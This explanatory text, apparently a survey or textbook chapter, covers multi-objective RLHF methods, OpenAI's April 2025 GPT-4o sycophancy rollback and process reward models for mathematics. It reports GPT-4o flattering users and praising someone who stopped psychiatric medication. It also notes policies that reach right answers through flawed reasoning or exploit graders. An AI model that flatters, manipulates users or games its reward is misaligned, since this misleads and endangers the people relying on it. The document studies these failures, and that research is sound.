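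In theory, a fixed weight should be able to do just as well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem with a KL penalty. For any λ, the best policy is the usual KL-penalised optimum with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, and its average cost never rises as λ increases. As long as some policy can keep the cost strictly below the limit, the problem reduces to finding the right λ.

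Chittepu and colleagues call $\lambda$ a shadow price for harm, the amount of reward $r$ worth giving up to lower the cost $c$ by one unit. They estimate it by binary search on answers sampled from a frozen model, then use $r-\lambda c$ to choose the best of $n$ answers, without training the policy.

A developer who knew the right weight on harm in advance could therefore fix it from the start. Safe RLHF finds the weight during training, so developers only have to choose a limit on harm, which is easier to interpret than a weight. The experiment doesn't show whether the seven fixed weights did worse because none was close to the right value or because a changing weight improves training.

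Developers who try many weights are usually looking for the Pareto front. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and the front consists of all such policies. Suppose training could produce only these three:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects R. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, P scores $10w$, Q scores $10(1-w)$ and R scores 4. At least one of P and Q always scores 5 or more. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states the general rule that no choice of weights reaches the parts of the front that curve inwards.

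A Lagrange multiplier has the same problem, because at any moment it is another weight. If the limit requires harmlessness of at least 3, R is the most helpful policy that qualifies, but training prefers P until λ reaches 1 and Q after that. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

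*SURF* (2026) lists other ways to combine goals, including Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest shortfall from the ideal. If the ideal is 10 on both goals, P and Q each fall short by 10 on one of them, while R falls short by at most 6, so R scores best.

The gap in the front closes if a policy can mix its answers. Behaving like P half the time and like Q the other half gives an average of 5 on both goals, which beats R. Language models sample their answers, so such mixtures are possible in principle. This is why the theory needs only one multiplier. Real training changes a network's weights in small steps and may not find the mixture. Users might not want it either, because half the answers would be dangerous and the other half useless.

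### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's 2023 chat models used a rule instead of a weighted sum. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model might struggle to do both jobs well. Each model was more accurate than the other on its own task. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was right 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

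During PPO, the reward was the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the chosen score to an unbounded scale and normalised it, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score is 0.14, the rule gives it 0.14, but if its safety score is 0.16, the rule gives it 0.9. Above the threshold, a higher safety score does not increase the reward. On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect, so an answer that is both safe and useful may score no higher than a bare refusal.

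The threshold also missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. On untagged prompts, the 45% it missed would receive their full helpfulness score. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also flag more safe ones.

### What an average hides

Under Safe RLHF, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. With a limit of zero, a policy that had only answers A and B from the earlier example could still give the harmful answer A a third of the time, because ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−1) = 0.

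A policy can meet the limit on average cost and still produce rare, severe harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which is within the limit. A stricter limit, such as the −3 in the later Beaver rounds, leaves some margin but still applies only to the average.

The cost model may not measure how severe a harm is. Its training data record which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is harmful at all, but not how much damage either could do. The model might therefore score an answer that could help someone kill thousands of people as only slightly more harmful than a crude insult.

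Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. Developers estimate the average cost from a sample, so a policy can seem to meet the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. It then tests the finished policy on prompts kept out of training. For $m$ test answers with mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the policy passes if

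$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le L$$

where δ is the accepted risk of error and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Take a limit of zero, δ = 0.1, 400 answers and a standard deviation of 2, which add a margin of 0.13. A policy with a mean cost of −0.2 passes. One with a mean of −0.1 fails, although its measured average is within the limit, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

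Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the sample mean is normally distributed. It also treats "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome, but a developer who then goes back to the original model may be using a less safe model.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate policy passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and one run per limit, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 also preferred HC-RLHF's answers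 to Safe RLHF's, by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness.

Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee is harder to interpret because they trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of its cost scale. The proof still gives a reliable bound on the cost, but a limit of zero no longer marks the annotators' line between safe and harmful.

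The guarantee still covers only the average cost. In the example where one answer in 100 has a cost of 90, the policy would probably fail a test on 4,000 answers, because the extreme cost makes the standard deviation large. With 40,000 answers, the margin shrinks and the policy would probably pass. Harm that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear in either test. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues mention a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

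### Balancing the gradients

Other methods change the policy update. Each goal has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights improves that goal fastest. If one gradient is much longer than the other, following their sum can worsen the goal with the shorter gradient. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on multiple-gradient descent, an older algorithm that looks for a direction that improves every goal by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

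Suppose the gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0) and the gradient for harmlessness is (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), and moving in that direction lowers harmlessness, because (3, 1)·(−1, 1) = −2. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is about (0.15, 0.77), and moving in that direction improves both goals at the same rate, about 0.62. If no direction improves both, the algorithm stops.

Improving both goals at equal rates can be a drawback when one is close to its optimum and the other is far from it. GAPO, by Li and colleagues, first divides each gradient by its length. In the example, the resulting direction improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.59 and harmlessness at 0.21, in proportion to the lengths of the original gradients. To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the policy's last layer.

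The table shows average scores on the Safe RLHF test prompts for Mistral-7B trained with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The sign of the cost is reversed so that higher is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
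| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Safe RLHF hardly improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier fell too early. This fits the constrained objective, in which only helpfulness counts once the average cost is within the limit. A stricter limit might have given a better result, so the comparison reflects the choice of limit as much as the algorithms.

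The scores in the table also come from the same models that supplied the rewards, so some of the gains could be due to overoptimisation. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO creates another difficulty when developers add rewards together. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two answers to a prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the sums are 0 and 1. In another group, the first answer again earns neither but the second earns both, so the sums are 0 and 2. The calculation below uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.

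| Sums in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.707 and +0.707 | −0.707 and +0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.414 | −0.707 and +0.707 | −1.414 and +1.414 |

GRPO reinforces the second answer equally in both groups, although that answer met twice as many goals in one group as in the other. GDPO preserves this difference by normalising each reward within the group before adding the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

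GDPO still loses some information. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. All the sums are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO can distinguish.

On a benchmark of calls to software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model first learned to stay under the limit, the easier goal, at the expense of accuracy. On AIME, a competition benchmark, accuracy fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% to about 2%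 with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

Lowering the weight on length, which was expected to shift the priority back to accuracy, changed the share of overlong answers very little at 0.75 and 0.5. Only 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. A weight therefore doesn't reliably express how much a goal matters when one goal is much easier to achieve than another.

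### Keeping the main goal first

Making one reward conditional on another loses information. If the length reward depends on correctness, for example, all wrong answers get the same length reward, whether they are short or long. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information but prevents the secondary goal from overriding the main one.

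Suppose a wrong but short answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +1.5 for length, and length has a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is +0.25, so training reinforces a wrong answer. The method of Yuan and colleagues, PAPO, adds the two advantages as usual when their signs agree. When they disagree, it uses

$$A=A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{second}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

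where α is the weight on the secondary goal. The bracket is always between 0 and 1, so a conflict can shrink the main advantage but never reverse it. In the example the result is −0.05. A final normalisation may shift all the advantages, but it preserves their order, so an answer that was below average on the main goal can't overtake one that was above average.

The PPO version applies the formula to every token and estimates the expected reward for each goal separately. This matters because the goals may be compatible in one part of an answer and conflict in another.

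Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correct answers of at most 8,000 tokens and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |
| PPO | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6% | 80.3% |

Only PAPO improved both measures. Some benchmarks are small (each year's AIME has 30 problems), so individual results are noisy. GDPO did no better than GRPO here, although it did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage seems to depend on the setup.

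Yuan and colleagues also tested PAPO on models that answer questions about images, with safety as the main goal and helpfulness as the secondary one. Safety improved and the answers remained helpful. But the guarantee is weaker for a graded score such as safety than for correctness, because it preserves only the distinction between above-average and below-average answers. With α = 0.5, a very safe answer with advantages of +1.0 for safety and −2 for helpfulness gets a combined advantage of 0.24. An answer barely safer than average, with +0.1 for safety and +2 for helpfulness, gets 1.1, so training favours the less safe answer.

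### Who chooses the limit

With all of these algorithms, people must decide how much harm is acceptable or which goal comes first. Dai and colleagues chose limits of 0 and −3, Meta chose a threshold of 0.15, and users of HC-RLHF must choose both a limit and an accepted risk of error. With PAPO, someone must name the main goal, and Yuan and colleagues urge developers to check that their order of priority fits the intended use.

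Dai and colleagues also chose what counts as harm. One of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF covers discussion of divisive topics and political ideologies, so the limit on harm can also discourage ordinary political conversation. The 70 annotators had little room to disagree with this definition, because the researchers selected them by how accurately they matched the researchers' own answers and accepted a batch of labels only if researchers agreed with at least 90% of a sample.

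Li and colleagues offer a version of GAPO in which each user's preferences set the weights. It beat a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were fairly even and did slightly worse when they strongly favoured one goal. Personal weights make sense for matters of taste such as length or tone, but they are less suitable for harm, because a user who wants dangerous instructions would give harmlessness a low weight.

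## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can influence a chatbot's training by rating its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines it broadly, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as endorsing a user's false belief that is revealed in the prompt. The narrow kind is easier to test because a grader can check the belief against the facts. But much of what GPT-4o did falls outside the narrow definition, since a model can encourage a rash decision without stating anything false.

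### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) is short, and most of the detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model extravagantly praising trivial messages. In one case, it congratulated someone who reported stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company linked this behaviour to risks around mental health and emotional over-reliance.

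By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with each conversation. Changing the prompt needs no retraining, so it was the fastest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### How user ratings can outweigh another reward

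OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, developers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. When choosing the several rewards used in reinforcement learning, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them.

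The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus a weight times the user score. The last column of the table applies to a policy that starts out giving each answer half the time and is trained to the optimum under a KL penalty of strength 0.05.

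| Weight on user score | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 73% |

The flattering answer overtakes the honest one at a weight of about 0.43. The primary scores are the same in every row, with the honest answer ahead by 0.3. The flattering answer leads by 0.7 with users, and at a weight of 0.5 that lead counts for 0.35, more than the honest answer's 0.3. At a weight of 0.4, the policy already flatters 40% of the time, even though the honest answer still has the higher total.

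Changes that are harmless alone can also combine to put the flattering answer ahead. With a weight of 0.3 on the user score, the honest answer leads by 0.09. Suppose a second change, such as new training data, adds 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. The second change alone would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.03.

OpenAI describes the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the user giving the rating is also the one being flattered, and usually gives it before finding out whether the advice was good. Contractors who compare answers to someone else's question have less reason to enjoy the flattery, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that human evaluators, and reward models trained on their choices, still sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic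 answer to a truthful one.

Most of the repairs in the earlier sections would do little about this, because they target a reward model's errors. A model of thumbs ratings could predict every click correctly and still reward flattery, because users click thumbs-up on flattering answers. A more direct remedy is to penalise sycophancy itself, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a formula for a penalty on unwarranted agreement. Developers could also set a limit on sycophancy, as Safe RLHF does for harm. Both approaches require a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not have.

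### Why the review missed it

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
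| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No warning reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

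The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had begun using as a reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI had good metrics, but some testers were uneasy about the update. It relied on the metrics and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' judgement was subjective, but it was the only check that picked up the problem.

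According to a *New York Times* report summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, the new version, which staff called HH, won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the report is right, OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch and misjudged how much it mattered.

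### What OpenAI established and what it only suspected

OpenAI reports as fact that it added the user-rating reward, that its release process had no sycophancy test and that it launched despite the testers' unease. It is more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it describes the user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

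The rollback can't show which changes made the model more sycophantic, because it removed them all at once. Developers usually separate the effects of changes with an ablation, in which they retrain the model with one change left out and compare the results, but neither account reports one. OpenAI also did not explain what the primary reward signal was or publish the reward weights, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the A/B test results or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

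The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping its models' behaviour, but in the second it describes the reward based on them as an addition. Perhaps the company had previously used the ratings differently. Outsiders also can't tell whether the new reward would have caused the problem alone, or whether giving it a smaller weight would have prevented the problem.

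### Promised changes

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery only if people come to regret it. The company also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. This could work against the other fixes if a user chooses a personality that always agrees.

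The second account focuses on the release process. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

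These changes make reviewers more likely to catch a sycophantic model, but they don't stop training from producing one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. Targeted measures might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require larger changes to how developers train models.

### Sycophancy as a negative reward

OpenAI did change the training for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes scoring answers for sycophancy on conversations that resemble real use, then using the score as a reward signal in training. In the invented example, suppose the honest answer has a sycophancy score of 0.1 and the flattering one 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 times these scores from the totals in the last row gives 1.08 and 0.99, so the honest answer again has the higher total.

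On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main, and 0.040 for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. In early A/B tests, which measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers, it was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The comparison was with the version of GPT-4o in use at the time, not the one OpenAI withdrew in April, so the improvement goes beyond undoing that update.

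OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for training and testing, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploit the grader. The drop in sycophancy on real traffic is better evidence because nobody picked those conversations to provoke it, but OpenAI called that measurement preliminary.

GPT-4o itself stayed available until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model at that point. Returning to the earlier version had removed the April update's effects but had not made GPT-4o's sycophancy low.

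### Later tests of related behaviour

OpenAI's later publications focus more on emotional reliance and mental health than on sycophancy itself. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The work reduced by 65–80% the share of responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

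OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to test a new model on ordinary conversations before release. Developers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer, let the new model write a replacement and have a grader check it for unwanted behaviour. Such a test could have shown in April 2025 how the update answered typical users, provided the grader checked for sycophancy.

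In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, none of them called sycophancy. The closest are reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs and encouraging harmful emotional reliance. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 in cases per 100,000 answers.

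| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In both cases the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the observed rate was well above it. Forecasts were usually closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all predictions. The method also regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a model and a user influence each other over many turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

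By August 2026, OpenAI was testing longer exchanges with simulated users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for that month's ChatGPT models, reports such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but has no section on sycophancy. The share of acceptable answers about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released the model because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and it said it would keep monitoring. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from real users than to a warning from another test, but this time it had measured bad responses rather than whether users liked the answers.

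## Step-by-step marking of mathematical solutions

User ratings, preference comparisons and answer-key scores are all given for a finished answer, so they don't show which steps earned the reward. A more direct approach is to mark every step of a solution, as a mathematics teacher would, and train a reward model on the marks. The resulting model is called a process reward model (PRM), whereas an outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on whether the final answer is right.

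In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of reward model from GPT-4 and compared how well they picked out correct solutions to competition problems. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and the researchers chose not to train it by reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore evidence about best-of-n selection and do not show what a policy learns when step scores are its reward.

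### What the annotators marked

Annotators saw a problem, its correct final answer and a solution with one step per line, and labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, such as restating an equation. All remaining steps were negative. In about 95% of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step. This kept the amount of work close to that of judging whole solutions, because someone judging a whole solution without an answer key also has to look for its first mistake.

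The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. A reward model learns little from obviously wrong solutions, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their latest PRM rated highly. Only 14% of the solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

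To get enough problems, "Let's Verify Step by Step" moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set. The remaining 500 became a common test set, known as MATH-500.

### From step scores to a choice of solution

The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. This slightly favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both solutions 0.98. The choice made little difference here, as accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% with either rule, whether neutral steps counted as correct or incorrect.

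The table compares the two reward models with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Lightman and colleagues took the exam questions from tests released after they had assembled the pretraining data.

| Selection method | MATH, best of 1,860 | Recent science and mathematics exams, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

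On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, a mild form of overoptimisation that the PRM did not show.

However, the ORM was trained on a different dataset, about ten times as large as PRM800K and with no overlap. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human annotators to label training data for much smaller reward models, much as Gao and colleagues used their gold model. These small models were trained on the same solutions and differed only in their labels. Step labels beat whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat labels based on the answer key, because the key is only used to check the final answer, so solutions with faulty reasoning can be labelled correct.

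They attribute the advantage to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that one more is wrong is not very informative, but a step label shows where the mistake is.

The PRM still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The PRM accepted a step that counted only five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour, which gave a probability of 5/30. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the probability is 10/30.

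### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. However, the methods differed when people checked the reasoning behind right answers.

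Their process-based policy learned to imitate solutions written by people. Over several rounds, their outcome-based policy generated solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either majority voting or a reward model chose among them.

| Policy training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
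|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The last column is noisy. Counting only the flaws that both annotators saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every flaw that either saw would raise it to 31.7%.

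In one example, the problem is to find how many face masks someone uses every two days if they use six a day. The outcome-trained policy wrote that there are "2 days in a day", but it then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12, so marking only the final answer can't penalise the false statement.

The ORM did almost as well as the PRM, probably because recognising sound steps was easier for it than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-key labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

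The two papers are compatible because they differ in scale, difficulty and what they measured. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about an eightieth of PRM800K. In Lightman and colleagues' simulations, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and the advantage of step labels appeared when both had plenty of data. GSM8K problems need fewer steps than MATH problems, so mistakes are easier for an ORM to locate. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the 78.2% counted as correct may include some with flawed reasoning.

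### Two meanings of a step score

A step score can measure either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed from there. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these correctness and value. The invented examples below show how the two can differ.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of reaching the right answer |
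|---|---|---|
| A substitution that simplifies the problem | Yes | 0.90 |
| A valid expansion that leads nowhere | Yes | 0.10 |
| A slip in arithmetic that the model usually notices | No | 0.75 |
| A misreading of the question | No | 0.02 |

The labels in PRM800K mainly record whether each step is correct. PPO's value function estimates value, the expected reward from continuing a partial solution. Value depends on which model continues the solution, because a stronger model recovers from more mistakes. A process reward model (PRM) trained on value may therefore be useful for deciding which partial solution to continue, but unreliable for showing a student which line is wrong.

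### Monte Carlo labels

Labels for a step's value are cheaper because they need no annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a language model continue a solution several times from a given step, then checks the final answers against the answer key. The share of correct answers estimates the step's value, a technique called Monte Carlo estimation. If 6 of 8 continuations reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. With so few samples the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15.

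A wrong step can score well when the score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Suppose the problem is 12 × 15 + 20 and a step gives 12 × 15 as 170. In six of eight continuations, the model corrects the error and gets 200. In the other two, it continues from 170 and gets 190. The wrong step therefore scores 0.75. A wrong step can also score well if a later mistake cancels it or the rest of the solution doesn't use it. A correct step in a hard problem may score zero because the model that continues it is too weak to finish the solution.

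For training, Wang and colleagues used a simpler label that counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds. A step with 1 success in 8 gets the same label as a step with 6 in 8, and the label becomes more lenient as more continuations are sampled. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, the step is labelled good 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Checked against 160 steps marked by hand, these labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. The fractional scores moved closer to the human marks as continuations increased, but PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

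The method used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions. On MATH-500, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote 256 solutions to each problem. The Math-Shepherd PRM chose a right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because their dataset is larger and partly because the human labels in PRM800K were for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from Llama's. Monte Carlo labels require an answer key, so they can't be used for proofs.

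### Finding the first mistake

ProcessBench, introduced by Chujie Zheng and others, directly tests whether a PRM can locate an error, whereas best-of-n only shows whether it picks good solutions. The benchmark contains solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People marked the first mistake in each solution or confirmed that there was none. A model must identify the first incorrect step or classify the solution as correct.

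The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A model that finds the first mistake in 80% of flawed solutions but accepts only 20% of correct ones gets an F1 of 32, below the plain average of 50. A model that never reports a mistake gets zero. Guessing from position alone finds the first wrong step in only about 19–23% of flawed solutions, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

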